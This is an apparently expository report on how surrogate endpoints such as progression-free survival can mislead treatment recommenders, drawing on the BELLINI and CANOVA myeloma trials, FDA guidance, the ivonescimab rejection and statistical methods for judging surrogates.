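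The CANOVA trial enrolled only patients with t(11;14) and compared venetoclax plus dexamethasone with pomalidomide, another myeloma drug, plus dexamethasone. JNCCN 360's *Partial Clinical Hold Lifted by FDA on Venetoclax Study in Multiple Myeloma* reports that the FDA let the trial resume after the company agreed to revise the protocol. Mateos and colleagues presented the results for 263 patients at a myeloma congress in 2023. Median PFS was 9.9 months on venetoclax and 5.8 months on pomalidomide, but the hazard ratio of 0.82 was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), so the trial missed its primary endpoint. Median overall survival (OS) was 32.4 months on venetoclax and 24.5 months on pomalidomide, with a hazard ratio of 0.70 (0.47 to 1.03).

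CANOVA used a different comparison drug and no bortezomib, so it did not repeat the BELLINI subgroup analysis. But a model that had learned a hazard ratio of 0.12 from 35 patients would have greatly overestimated how much venetoclax delayed progression in CANOVA. The survival result in CANOVA was, if anything, more favourable than the PFS result, whereas in BELLINI as a whole it was less favourable.

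### A thought experiment: a recommender trained on BELLINI

No developer appears to have trained a treatment recommender on BELLINI. But suppose a team had used the data from the first analysis to train a model to predict PFS with and without venetoclax. The ASCO Post reports PFS hazard ratios for four groups defined by earlier treatment, and all four favour venetoclax (0.46 to 0.75), so the model would probably have recommended it to almost everyone.

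The first analysis implies that if 1,000 similar patients had followed that advice, about 98 more would have died over the same follow-up than without venetoclax. The final analysis implies about 31 more deaths, an excess that could be due to chance.

Unlike the Turkish lung cancer records, this dataset would have had random assignment, a placebo and careful counting of deaths. The recommendation would still have been wrong for most patients, because the model would have optimised the wrong outcome. Penalising severe side effects would not have fixed this, because they were equally common in both groups. A model trained on OS data from the first analysis would have recommended against venetoclax. Trained on the final data, it would have estimated little difference for most patients and might have recommended venetoclax for those with t(11;14), based on very few deaths.

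### Testing a surrogate within one trial

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition. A surrogate is valid if a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the target outcome. Call the treatment *Z*, the surrogate *S* and the target outcome *T*. Statisticians usually check four conditions, known as the Prentice criteria:

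1. *Z* affects *S*.
2. *Z* affects *T*.
3. *S* is associated with *T*.
4. Once *S* is known, *Z* gives no further information about *T*, or P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

BELLINI illustrates how a surrogate can miss part of a treatment's effect. Among patients with a PFS of three months, most of those on placebo had probably progressed and moved to another treatment, while more of those on venetoclax had died of an infection. Patients with the same PFS would therefore have different survival prospects depending on the drug they took.

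It is difficult to show that a surrogate meets this standard. Researchers must show that no difference in *T* remains between the treatment groups after accounting for *S*, and a small trial can easily miss a real difference. The criteria also require the treatment to affect *T*, so a trial with no clear survival effect cannot satisfy them, even if the surrogate is good.

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992) suggested measuring how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate explains. A statistician estimates the treatment's effect on survival, *β*, usually as the logarithm of the hazard ratio, then adds the surrogate to the model and estimates the remaining effect, *β*ₛ. The proportion explained is 1 − *β*ₛ/*β*. If a treatment effect of −0.40 shrinks to −0.10 after adjustment, the surrogate explains 75 percent of it.

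The proportion explained can fall below zero or rise above 100 percent. In BELLINI's first analysis, *β* was 0.71, the logarithm of 2.03. Adjusting for progression would probably have made venetoclax look worse, because the patients taking it progressed later and still died more often. If *β*ₛ were, hypothetically, 1.00, the proportion explained would be −41 percent. The estimate is also very unstable when the treatment has little total effect, because it divides by *β*, which is then close to zero.

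### Testing a surrogate across trials

Trial-level surrogacy is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the target outcome across randomised trials. For PFS and OS, researchers collect the two hazard ratios from each trial, take their logarithms and fit a line:

log HR(OS) = *a* + *b* × log HR(PFS) + error

The R-squared of this regression is the share of the variation in survival effects that the PFS effects explain. A value of 1 means the line predicts every survival effect exactly, and 0 means the PFS effects don't help predict survival effects. Because trials vary in size and both hazard ratios are estimates, a careful analysis gives larger trials more weight and allows for error in both ratios.

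The correlation across trials can be very different from the correlation across patients. In this invented example, four trials each test a different drug, with three control patients and three treated patients. In every control group, a frail patient has a PFS of 2 months and an OS of 8, an average patient has 6 and 16, and a fit patient has 10 and 24. Each drug changes PFS by the same number of months for all three patients who take it, and its effect on OS is also the same for all three.

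| Trial | Effect on PFS (months) | Effect on OS (months) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | −2 |
| C | +4 | +2 |
| D | +4 | −2 |

Across all 24 patients, the correlation between PFS and OS is 0.87. Fitter patients do better on both measures. Across the four trials, however, the correlation between a drug's effect on PFS and its effect on OS is exactly zero. Drugs C and D both add four months of PFS, but one lengthens OS by two months and the other shortens it by two.

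Hospital records can usually provide only the patient-level correlation between PFS and overall survival. If patients with longer PFS also live longer, PFS is a useful sign of prognosis, but developers still need randomised trials to find out whether a drug that lengthens PFS will lengthen life. Even a strong trial-level result concerns average effects, which are not enough to choose between treatments for an individual patient.

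Researchers can also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the target outcome with reasonable confidence. Suppose the line fitted to earlier trials has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, and a prediction for a new trial has a standard error of 0.10 on the log scale. The 95 percent prediction interval stays below zero only if 0.5 × log HR(PFS) is less than −0.196, which requires a PFS hazard ratio below about 0.68.

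BELLINI's PFS hazard ratio of 0.63 would have passed this hypothetical threshold. The regression line would have predicted an OS hazard ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.97, but the trial found 2.03 at first and 1.19 in the end. Predictions from past trials depend on the new drug resembling the older ones. The regression may not apply to a drug that works in a new way and causes deaths that the older drugs did not.

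### What the reviews found

*The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology* (Prasad, Kim and colleagues, 2015) collected 65 trial-level correlations from 36 articles, covering several surrogates including PFS. The correlation was weak (0.7 or less) in 52 percent of cases, medium in 25 percent and strong (0.85 or more) in 23 percent. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an R-squared of 0.49, so in about half the cases the surrogate left most of the variation in survival effects unexplained. The articles generally used only some of the existing trials. Haslam, Hey and colleagues repeated the search with more studies in 2019, and again only a minority of the correlations were strong.

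The strength of the association depends on the cancer. In colorectal cancer treated with older chemotherapy, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2007) found a correlation of 0.99 between effects on PFS and effects on OS, which fell to 0.74 when they removed one influential trial. In metastatic breast cancer, Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues (2008) found a correlation of about 0.69 across patients but only 0.48 across trials, a milder form of the pattern in the invented example.

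How well effects on PFS predict effects on OS also depends on the type of drug. Blumenthal, Karuturi and colleagues (2015), at the FDA, analysed 14 trials in advanced lung cancer, including some of targeted drugs such as EGFR inhibitors, and found an R-squared of 0.08 between the two effects. Mushti, Mulkey and Sridhara (2018), also at the FDA, found 0.13 in trials of immunotherapy, which can keep some patients alive for a long time after a modest or unclear effect on PFS. A developer who wants to use PFS as a surrogate for OS therefore needs evidence from the same cancer and a similar type of drug.

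### How progression is measured, and what happens when patients drop out

For most solid cancers, radiologists choose several tumours on the first scan and track the sum of their diameters. They usually record progression when the sum has grown by at least 20 percent (and at least 5 millimetres) from its smallest value, or when a new tumour appears. In myeloma, doctors mainly track an abnormal protein that the cancer cells release into the blood or urine. An increase of at least 25 percent from its lowest level can count as progression if the absolute rise is large enough.

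Doctors can record progression only when they look for it. If a tumour crosses the threshold a week after a scan and the next scan is two months away, the patient's recorded PFS will be almost two months too long. This error matters little if both groups have scans on the same schedule, but it can create a false difference between them if side effects delay one group's scans, or if doctors in an unblinded trial look harder for progression in one group.

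Patients who leave before progressing cause a more serious problem. Statisticians usually count them only up to their last assessment, which again assumes that those who leave face the same risk as those who stay.

Suppose a drug has no effect on progression. In each group of 100 patients, 50 will progress within six months, all after the first month. At one month, 20 patients in the drug group leave the trial because of side effects. They are frailer than average, and 16 of them later progress unobserved. Among the 80 who remain, 34 progress, or 42.5 percent, compared with 50 percent in the control group. Under a constant hazard, the drug would appear to have a PFS hazard ratio of 0.80 despite having no effect on progression. The bias can also favour the control group, for instance if frail patients leave that group early.

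In BELLINI, 26 percent of patients stopped venetoclax and 11 percent stopped the placebo because of side effects, according to the 2021 abstract. Stopping a drug does not necessarily bias PFS if staff keep testing for progression, and dropout alone would be unlikely to produce an 11-month difference in median PFS. OS is easier to protect from this bias because staff can still find out whether a patient is alive after the scans stop.

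### The case for PFS

A trial can measure PFS sooner than overall survival. In BELLINI, median PFS on placebo was under a year, while more than half of the patients in both groups were still alive after almost four years.

Delayed progression can also help patients directly, though longer PFS does not always improve quality of life. Cortese reports that myeloma symptoms worsened after a median of 12.5 months on venetoclax and 4.3 months on placebo. Some patients would accept a higher risk of early death for eight more months without worse symptoms. They would need to know about that risk to make the choice, and a recommender trained on PFS would not show it.

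Later treatment can hide a real survival benefit when patients in the control group cross over to the new drug, as some did in FLAURA. Even without crossover, long survival after progression adds variation that obscures an earlier gain. *Detecting an Overall Survival Benefit That Is Derived From Progression-Free Survival* (Broglio and Berry, 2009) simulates trials in which a drug lengthens PFS but has no effect after progression, so any PFS gain carries over to overall survival. When the PFS result had a p-value of 0.001, the chance of a statistically significant overall survival result was over 90 percent if patients typically lived two months after progression, but under 20 percent if they lived 24 months.

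These arguments explain why an effective drug might fail to show a survival benefit, but they do not explain the early deaths in BELLINI. Crossover to an effective drug would normally make survival in the two groups more similar, and it could not have caused eight fatal infections in the venetoclax group.

PI3K inhibitors, which block an enzyme involved in the growth of some blood cancers, raised a similar concern. In a trial in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, the PI3K inhibitor duvelisib roughly halved the hazard of progression or death, but with longer follow-up the hazard ratio for death was 1.09 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.51). The FDA issued a warning about duvelisib in 2022. That year, an FDA advisory committee voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future approvals of PI3K inhibitors should rest on randomised trials.

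### The FDA's position on survival data

In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA recommends designing every randomised cancer trial to assess OS, even when another measure is the primary endpoint. It advises companies to state in advance how large an increase in the hazard of death they want to rule out, and to record enough deaths to do so. For large trials, it also recommends early analyses that can detect harm before many more patients take the drug. The guidance is not binding and remained a draft in early 2026.

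Ruling out harm requires more deaths than many trials record. The standard error of a log hazard ratio is roughly √(1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the deaths in each group. With BELLINI's final 78 and 36 deaths, it is 0.20. Even if the estimated hazard ratio had been exactly 1, the confidence interval would have reached 1.48, so the trial could not have ruled out a large increase in deaths. A trial with equal groups and an estimated hazard ratio of 1 would need about 225 deaths to exclude a 30 percent increase, about twice as many as BELLINI had. The FDA warns that unequal randomisation, such as BELLINI's two to one, can reduce precision further.

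Under the guidance, companies also cannot use a good result in one subgroup to claim success for a trial that failed overall, although a bad subgroup result may be enough to restrict a drug's use. The result in BELLINI's t(11;14) subgroup was therefore a reason to run CANOVA, but it was not enough for approval.

Bishal Gyawali, an oncologist quoted in OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials*, asks whether the agency means overall survival as a test of safety, which requires that patients not die sooner on the drug, or of efficacy, which requires that they live longer. When overall survival is not the primary endpoint, the guidance concentrates on safety. The guidance still allows accelerated approval, based on a "reasonably likely" surrogate, when the survival data are uncertain.

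FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* lists a January 2026 draft on using two other surrogates in myeloma, complete response and minimal residual disease (the myeloma cells that remain after treatment), to support accelerated approval. Venetoclax improved both in BELLINI. A recommender trained on either would probably have given the same advice as one trained on PFS.

### The rejection of ivonescimab

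In November 2026 the FDA declined to approve ivonescimab for patients with EGFR-mutated lung cancer that had grown despite treatment with an EGFR inhibitor. Ivonescimab is an antibody that blocks PD-1, which restrains immune cells, and VEGF, which helps tumours grow blood vessels. The application relied on HARMONi, a randomised trial that compared chemotherapy plus ivonescimab with chemotherapy plus a placebo.

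PFS and OS were both primary endpoints. Median PFS was 6.8 months with ivonescimab and 4.4 months without it, and the hazard of progression or death was 48 percent lower with the drug, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *FDA Rejects Promising Lung Cancer Drug Despite 48% Reduction in Risk* (2026). BioSpace's *Summit’s ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny* reports a median OS of 16.8 months with ivonescimab and 14 months without it. The hazard ratio for death was 0.79, which was not statistically significant.

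The developer, Summit Therapeutics, says the FDA found that the PFS benefit did not support approval without a statistically significant overall survival benefit. Summit had acknowledged before applying that the agency considered a significant survival benefit necessary (Summit Therapeutics, 2025). It argued that patients had few good alternatives and that the results were consistent across regions.

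The FDA's letter also gives reasons unrelated to the choice of endpoint. BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection letter reveals FDA’s deeper concerns about trial design, safety* reports that the agency called the PFS gain "modest" given the added toxicity. The agency also could not tell whether the gain applied to American patients, because 257 of the 275 progressions and deaths occurred in patients enrolled in China.

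Summit had submitted longer follow-up data to strengthen its case. Among 165 Western patients, the hazard ratio for death fell from 0.98 in April 2025 to 0.84 that September and 0.76 in June 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *Summit Therapeutics updates ivonescimab survival data ahead of FDA decision date*. Early survival data can therefore understate a benefit as well as exaggerate a harm. But the FDA treated these analyses as exploratory because Summit had not planned them in advance and the survival data for China and the West had different cutoff dates.

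Unlike venetoclax in BELLINI, ivonescimab had a survival estimate that favoured the drug. Summit reports that side effects of treatment killed four patients on ivonescimab and five on placebo. The drug may well lengthen life, but the FDA objected that the company had not shown this. The agency recommended a new trial in several regions and said the trial could succeed on OS, PFS or another measure of clinical benefit. It has previously accepted PFS as a basis for approving lung cancer drugs if the effect is "substantial and statistically robust", according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Reiterates Preference For Overall Survival Data For Lung Cancer Approvals*.

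## Why a valid trial surrogate can still misdirect individual recommendations

Trial-level surrogacy, discussed in the myeloma case, helps determine whether a drug works on average. A treatment recommender is used to choose which patients to treat, and even a surrogate that matches the target perfectly on average can lead to the wrong recommendation for an individual.

Consider an invented drug that affects three kinds of patient differently.

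| Patients | Share of population | Effect on surrogate (months) | Effect on target (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 20% | +4 | −1 |
| Average | 60% | +2 | +3 |
| Fit | 20% | −1 | +1 |

The drug's average effect is 1.8 months on both the surrogate and the target outcome, so a trial in this population would find that the surrogate matched the target exactly. A recommender that maximises the surrogate would give the drug to frail and average patients and withhold it from fit ones, gaining 1.6 months per patient on the target outcome. This is worse than not personalising treatment at all, since giving everyone the drug gains 1.8 months. Giving it only to average and fit patients gains 2.0 months.

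An average match is also easy to produce. Margueritte and colleagues show in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that almost any measurement the treatment changes will match after rescaling. If a drug adds six months of life on average and raises a blood marker by two units, tripling the change in the marker gives the correct average effect, even if the marker is unrelated to survival. The match may also disappear in a different population. If 60 percent of the patients in the table were frail and 20 percent average, the mean effect would be 2.6 months on the surrogate and 0.2 months on the target.

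### Treatment rules and surrogate regret

In *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, Xu, Mao and colleagues measure a surrogate by the decisions it leads to. Let *x* be a patient's characteristics, *S* the surrogate and *T* the target outcome, with higher values better for both. *T*(1) is the patient's outcome with treatment and *T*(0) the outcome without it. The average difference among similar patients is called the conditional average treatment effect:

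*τ*ₜ(*x*) = E[*T*(1) − *T*(0) | *x*]

*τ*ₛ(*x*) = E[*S*(1) − *S*(0) | *x*]

The best rule for the target, *d*ₜ, treats a patient when *τ*ₜ(*x*) is above zero. The best rule for the surrogate, *d*ₛ, treats a patient when *τ*ₛ(*x*) is above zero. Surrogate regret is the loss in the target outcome from following *d*ₛ instead of *d*ₜ. Writing 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment, it equals

E[*τ*ₜ(*x*) × (*d*ₜ(*x*) − *d*ₛ(*x*))]

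The bracket is zero for patients on whom the two rules agree, so only the others add to the regret. In the invented example, the frail 20 percent lose a month because they are given a drug they should not have had, and the fit 20 percent miss a one-month gain, so the regret averages 0.4 months per patient. A surrogate can disagree with the target about many patients and still have low regret if those patients had little to gain or lose.

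### High correlation with opposite effects

Xu and colleagues give three counterexamples to common ideas of a good surrogate. One concerns correlation. A coin flip decides whether each patient gets the treatment (*A* = 1) or not (*A* = 0). Half the patients have some favourable characteristic (*X* = 1), such as being fit, and half do not (*X* = 0). The outcomes are

*S* = *A* + *aX* + noise

*T* = −*A* + *aX* + noise

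where the two noise terms are independent and have a variance of 1. Treatment raises everyone's surrogate by one and lowers everyone's target outcome by one. Fitness raises both by *a*. The covariance of *S* and *T* is (*a*² − 1)/4 and each has a variance of (*a*² + 5)/4, so their correlation is (*a*² − 1)/(*a*² + 5).

When *a* is 10, the correlation between the surrogate and the target is 99/105, or about 0.94, so the surrogate explains 89 percent of the target's variation. But the surrogate rule treats everyone, although treating no one would be best, and the regret is one unit per patient. The correlation comes almost entirely from fitness, which the treatment does not change.

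Checking treated and untreated patients separately would not expose the problem. In another counterexample, treatment lowers the surrogate and raises the target for everyone, so a rule based on the surrogate would withhold a treatment that helps every patient. Yet the correlation between surrogate and target within each group is *β*²/(*β*² + 4), where *β* is the effect of the favourable characteristic. When *β* is 10, the correlation is 0.96.

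A trial that measured the target would reveal both failures, because the treatment's average effects on the surrogate and the target have opposite signs. The remaining counterexample is harder to detect because the treatment improves both outcomes for everyone.

### When there is not enough treatment for everyone

Suppose two groups of equal size could benefit from a treatment. In the first group, it raises the surrogate by 3 and the target outcome by 3. In the second, it raises the surrogate by 5 but the target outcome by only 1. If everyone can have the treatment, the surrogate rule treats everyone, which is correct. If only half can have it, the rule selects the second group, which has the larger surrogate effect but benefits less. The table gives the average gain in the target outcome across everyone, including those who go untreated.

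| Share treated | Surrogate rule | Random allocation | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At 50 percent, random allocation would do twice as much good as the surrogate rule. Other measures are therefore useful alongside regret. Xu and colleagues define surrogate gain, the improvement over treating nobody (here 0.5), and surrogate efficiency, the improvement over random allocation (here −0.5). A rule can have a positive gain and a negative efficiency, so a hospital that only compared outcomes before and after adopting such a rule would consider it a success.

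When everyone can have the treatment, a surrogate-based rule is safe if the effects on the surrogate and the target have the same sign for each kind of patient, whatever their sizes. This applies when a doctor is choosing between two drugs that are both in stock. When treatment is limited, as with intensive care beds or early doses of a vaccine, the effects on the surrogate must also rank patients in the same order as the effects on the target, or at least put the same patients above the cut-off.

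Both conditions concern the treatment's effect on the target in particular kinds of patient, which researchers used the surrogate to avoid measuring. Xu and colleagues offer a partial solution, a method that can combine a small or slow study that recorded the target with a larger one that recorded only the surrogate, provided both come from the same population. The method works poorly when many patients have effects close to zero, because a small estimation error then reverses the recommendation.

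Xu and colleagues tested the method on advertising data, not patients. The public dataset, from the advertising company Criteo, covers 25.3 million users, and Criteo had withheld adverts from a random subset of them. The target outcome was a purchase, which 0.23 percent of users made. The surrogates were a visit to the website and effective exposure to the advert. Xu and colleagues compared rules that could show adverts to between 5 and 20 percent of users, and they describe the regret as small in every case, at no more than 0.000195 purchases per user.

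Purchases were rare, so the gains were small. With one of the four machine-learning methods and a limit of 5 percent, targeting by visits gained about 421 purchases per million users, 195 fewer than the estimated best rule, a loss of almost a third. Across all the methods and limits, the loss ranged from about 7 to 32 percent of the best rule's gain. The surrogates still beat random allocation every time, so they were useful for choosing whom to advertise to.

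### Surrogates that work in only some patients

A drug may raise a laboratory value by the same amount in two patients but help only one of them, because the other already had enough of whatever the test measures. The surrogate would then predict benefit for patients like the first but not for those like the second, and an average over both groups would hide the difference.

*Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of gefitinib, one of the older drugs in the lung cancer case. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2003 because tumours shrank in about 10.6 percent of patients with advanced disease. Later trials found no survival benefit in the whole population, but Li and colleagues report much higher response rates and a clear survival benefit in patients with EGFR mutations. This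 is weaker evidence about the surrogate than it looks, because the group with higher response rates was also the group that benefited. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a drug that works better in some patients does not make its surrogate invalid. The surrogate fails when the same improvement in it corresponds to different outcomes in different patients.

Their method separates the two. Like the approach of Le Coent and colleagues, it isolates the part of a treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate, but it lets that part vary with *x*. This part is the treatment's effect on the surrogate multiplied by the surrogate's effect on the log hazard, so it is zero if either effect is zero.

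Li and colleagues applied this to ACTG 175, a randomised trial in people with HIV, comparing the drug zidovudine alone with zidovudine plus didanosine. The surrogate was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, about 20 weeks after randomisation. Median follow-up was 143 weeks. The analysis produced three groups:

- In patients who started with low CD4 counts, the rise in CD4 carried a substantial part of the treatment effect.
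- In patients with higher counts and at least eight days of earlier HIV treatment, it carried less, and the effect appeared later.
- In patients with higher counts who were mostly new to treatment, it carried almost none.

A recommender trained on 20-week CD4 counts would therefore have had a reasonable basis for advising patients with low counts but almost none for advising the mostly untreated patients with higher counts. The combination might still have helped those patients in ways CD4 counts did not reflect, so the advice could have been right by luck.

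The evidence for these groups is limited. The outcome combined death, progression to AIDS and a fall of more than half in the CD4 count, so it partly measures the same thing as the surrogate, although Li and colleagues call it overall survival for convenience. The method also assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both CD4 and the outcome, which randomising the drugs does not guarantee. An algorithm found the groups in the data, and nobody appears to have confirmed them in another trial. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) repeats the analysis with a language model helping to choose the variables, but it uses the same trial.

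### The surrogate index

One remedy is to replace the single surrogate with a prediction of the target itself. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a surrogate index, which makes this prediction from several early measurements. Researchers use historical records that include the target to fit a model of its expected value given a patient's characteristics and early measurements, *h*(*x*, *s*) = E[*T* | *x*, *s*]. They then run a trial, collect only the early measurements, and compute *h* for each participant. If patients of a certain kind have a mean predicted survival of 30 months on the new drug and 26 months on the old one, the estimated effect for those patients is four months.

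*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method. Treatment in the trial must be free of confounding, which randomisation ensures. The treatment must give no further information about the target once the early measurements and the patient's characteristics are known. This is the last of the Prentice criteria, applied to a set of measurements. The relationship between the early measurements and the target must be the same in the historical records as in the trial.

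The Prentice condition is easier to defend with more measurements, because they can capture more of the ways a treatment works (*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, 2023). In BELLINI, an index built only on progression would have missed the fatal infections. Adding neutrophil counts and early infections might have helped, but records from before venetoclax existed could not have shown how dangerous an infection was for patients taking it.

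According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), capturing every pathway is not enough, because another factor may affect both the early measurements and the target. Suppose fit patients have better scans and also live longer, and the records do not show who is fit. The model will attribute some of the survival benefit of fitness to the scans, and will therefore overestimate the benefit of any drug that improves scans. Randomising the drug does not solve this, because the scan results themselves are not randomised.

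Much of the testing of the surrogate index has taken place in technology companies. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examines the method on 200 randomised experiments at Netflix and concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, running more and shorter experiments is worth the loss in reliability. A streaming service can accept less reliable results because it runs many experiments and can reverse most bad decisions, but a bad decision in a hospital can cause a death, which cannot be reversed.

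### Imputing the outcome and then choosing whom to treat

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, use the index to build a treatment rule. They fill in each person's missing long-term outcome with the index, then search for the rule with the best average imputed outcome. They prove that the assumptions that make the index valid for average effects are also enough for choosing a rule, and that somewhat weaker assumptions are enough too. An index that gets the size of a benefit wrong can still recommend the right treatment if it gets the sign right.

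In August 2018, *The Boston Globe* offered a discount to randomly selected digital subscribers, cutting the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Yang and colleagues analysed about 45,000 subscribers, using six months of payments and reading habits to impute long-term revenue. Once the actual long-term revenue was known, the rule learned from imputed revenue performed about as well as one learned from actual revenue, with no statistically detectable difference. It also did better than a rule learned directly from short-term proxies. They estimate that the method earned the newspaper $4–5 million more over three years than its existing practice.

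This is direct evidence that an index can improve individual decisions, but the conditions were favourable. Early and long-term revenue measure the same thing at different times, while a scan and a death are different kinds of event. The newspaper also kept randomising some offers after adopting the rule, to detect changes and update the rule. To do the same, a hospital would have to keep randomising some patients.

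### Learned surrogates

A surrogate index is awkward to use as a clinical trial endpoint because it depends on patients' characteristics before treatment. Margueritte and colleagues note that regulators generally do not accept this, partly because a company could influence the estimated effect through its choice of participants. The researchers instead look for a function *f* of post-treatment measurements, chosen so that the treatment's effect on *f* is as close as possible to its effect on the target for each kind of patient. They do this by minimising the average of (*τ*ₜ(*x*) − *τ*_f(*x*))², where *τ*_f(*x*) is the conditional effect on *f*.

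The more successful version uses past data to simulate each patient's measurements with and without treatment, then picks the function that best reproduces the predicted difference in the target. This requires the assumptions of the surrogate index and two more. The past data must record everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the results, and treatment must affect the early measurements of patients in the future trial as it did those of similar patients in the past.

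If a drug changes the surrogate measurements identically in old and young patients but helps only the young, no function of those measurements can distinguish the two groups. Margueritte and colleagues suggest taking the same measurements before and after treatment, which makes the later ones more likely to contain the relevant information.

The learned surrogate method was tested on simulated data and on the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial of early support for premature babies with low birth weight. The target was IQ at 36 months, and the surrogates were developmental measures taken up to 24 months. In the trial data held back for testing, the programme raised IQ by 6.47 points. The learned surrogate gave an average estimate of 5.49 points (95 percent interval 2.75 to 8.03), while two versions of the surrogate index gave 4.79 and 6.27. The learned surrogate had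 the smallest typical error, 1.35 points, but the intervals for all the methods overlap widely.

This test is closer to medicine than newspaper discounts are, but it was an easy one. The training and test data came from the same trial, so confounded treatment choices and a change of population could not have biased the result. The comparison also covered only the average effect, so the evidence that the method captures differences between individuals comes from the simulations.

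### Worst-case methods for new populations

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial shows the range of outcomes in each group, but not how each patient would have fared in the other group. The same trial data may therefore fit both a surrogate that improves in the patients who benefit from treatment and one that improves in the patients who are harmed by it.

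Most methods assume a particular pairing. Liu and colleagues instead consider a set of possible pairings and choose the function of the surrogate that best predicts individual treatment effects under the least favourable one. Their score is the share of variation in individual effects that the surrogate is guaranteed to explain. If a harmful pairing is possible, the function shrinks towards zero, which is in effect a recommendation against using the surrogate.

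A score above zero means that the effects on the transformed surrogate and on the target tend to point the same way under every pairing considered. If the score is zero, the data cannot establish this, but the surrogate may still be good. To apply the score to a new population, researchers must also assume that patients with the same baseline characteristics would have the same outcomes in both populations, and that the original trial included every kind of patient in the new population.

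The test used four trials in chronic kidney disease. The surrogate was the change in kidney filtration rate at 18 months, and the target was the change at two years. Liu and colleagues learned the function from each of three trials and applied it to a fourth, which had 255 patients and a directly measured treatment effect of 1.66 (standard error 0.72).

| Source trial | Treatment | Patients | Worst-case score (standard error) | Predicted effect in the fourth trial |
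|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A | Low-protein diet | 584 | 0.282 (0.182) | 2.34 |
| DAPA-CKD | Dapagliflozin | 4,041 | 0.596 (0.265) | 1.25 |
| ALTITUDE | Aliskiren | 8,150 | 0.000 (0.253) | 0.00 |

The target outcome was measured only six months after the surrogate and assessed the same organ function, yet the score ranged from zero to 0.6 depending on the source trial. The standard errors are large enough that chance could explain much of that range. Using the largest trial, the method predicted no effect, but the measured effect was 1.66. The method's caution led to this underestimate, but the usual method, which assumes that the two outcomes are unrelated once baseline characteristics are known, overshot with a prediction of 3.88 from the same trial.

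The fourth trial also tested a different treatment, a very-low-protein diet with supplements. There is little reason to expect patients to respond to it as they would to dapagliflozin or aliskiren, even if their baseline characteristics are identical. The method adjusts for differences between patients but not between treatments. The test also did not assess kidney failure, the outcome that matters most to patients, because it used the two-year filtration rate, which is itself a surrogate.

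## Colorectal cancer: toxicity and quality of life that the model never sees

Doctors usually treat metastatic colorectal cancer, bowel cancer that has spread to other organs, with fluorouracil and one other chemotherapy drug, either oxaliplatin or irinotecan. Giving all three tends to delay progression for longer but causes more severe side effects, and guidelines do not clearly identify which patients should have them. *Individualized Triplet Chemotherapy Decision-Making in Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (2025) describes a model that Kayaalp, Akkuş and colleagues built at Ankara University to predict which patients would have longer progression-free survival (PFS) with the third drug.

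The team hoped to spare other patients unnecessary toxicity, but the model has no information about it. The 66 items collected on each patient include blood tests, mutations, other illnesses and the organs to which the cancer had spread, but no side effects of chemotherapy and no account by the patient of their own quality of life. The lung cancer tool lacks this information too.

### Two regressions, one of them trained on six patients

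The model is a T-learner, named after the two regressions it uses. It works in three steps.

1. Developers fit a regression, *μ*₁, that predicts PFS in days, using only the patients who had three drugs.
2. They fit another, *μ*₀, using only the patients who did not.
3. For a new patient *x*, the software computes both predictions and subtracts them. The estimated benefit of the third drug is *μ*₁(*x*) − *μ*₀(*x*).

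If the predictions are 390 days with three drugs and 320 without, the estimated benefit is 70 days. Each regression is fitted only to its own group, so the method needs a reasonable number of patients in both groups. Of the 136 patients in Ankara, 128 had two drugs, two had one drug and six had three.

Both regressions use decision trees, which repeatedly divide patients by features such as age or a blood test. Kayaalp and colleagues mostly kept the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, which require at least 20 patients at the end of each branch, so a tree cannot divide six patients. If the published counts and settings are right, *μ*₁ gives every patient the same prediction, the average PFS of the six.

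The estimated benefit then depends almost entirely on *μ*₀, and it is largest for patients who are likely to progress quickly on two drugs. Those patients may need something better, but the model contains no evidence that a third drug would help them more than it would help other patients. The team found that patients with high CA19-9, a blood marker of poor prognosis, had a larger predicted benefit, which fits this explanation.

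An average over six patients is also imprecise. If PFS varies between patients with a standard deviation of 200 days, the average has a standard error of about 82 days. That is larger than the gain of about 67 days from a third drug in TRIBE2, a large randomised trial.

A larger sample would not fix the comparison's other weaknesses. Doctors chose which patients received three drugs and gave all of them bevacizumab, an antibody that blocks the growth of tumour blood vessels. The other patients received a mixture of antibodies. The subtraction therefore combines the effect of the third drug with differences in patients' fitness and antibody treatment. The team also describes no adjustment for patients whose cancer had not yet grown when data collection ended in February 2024.

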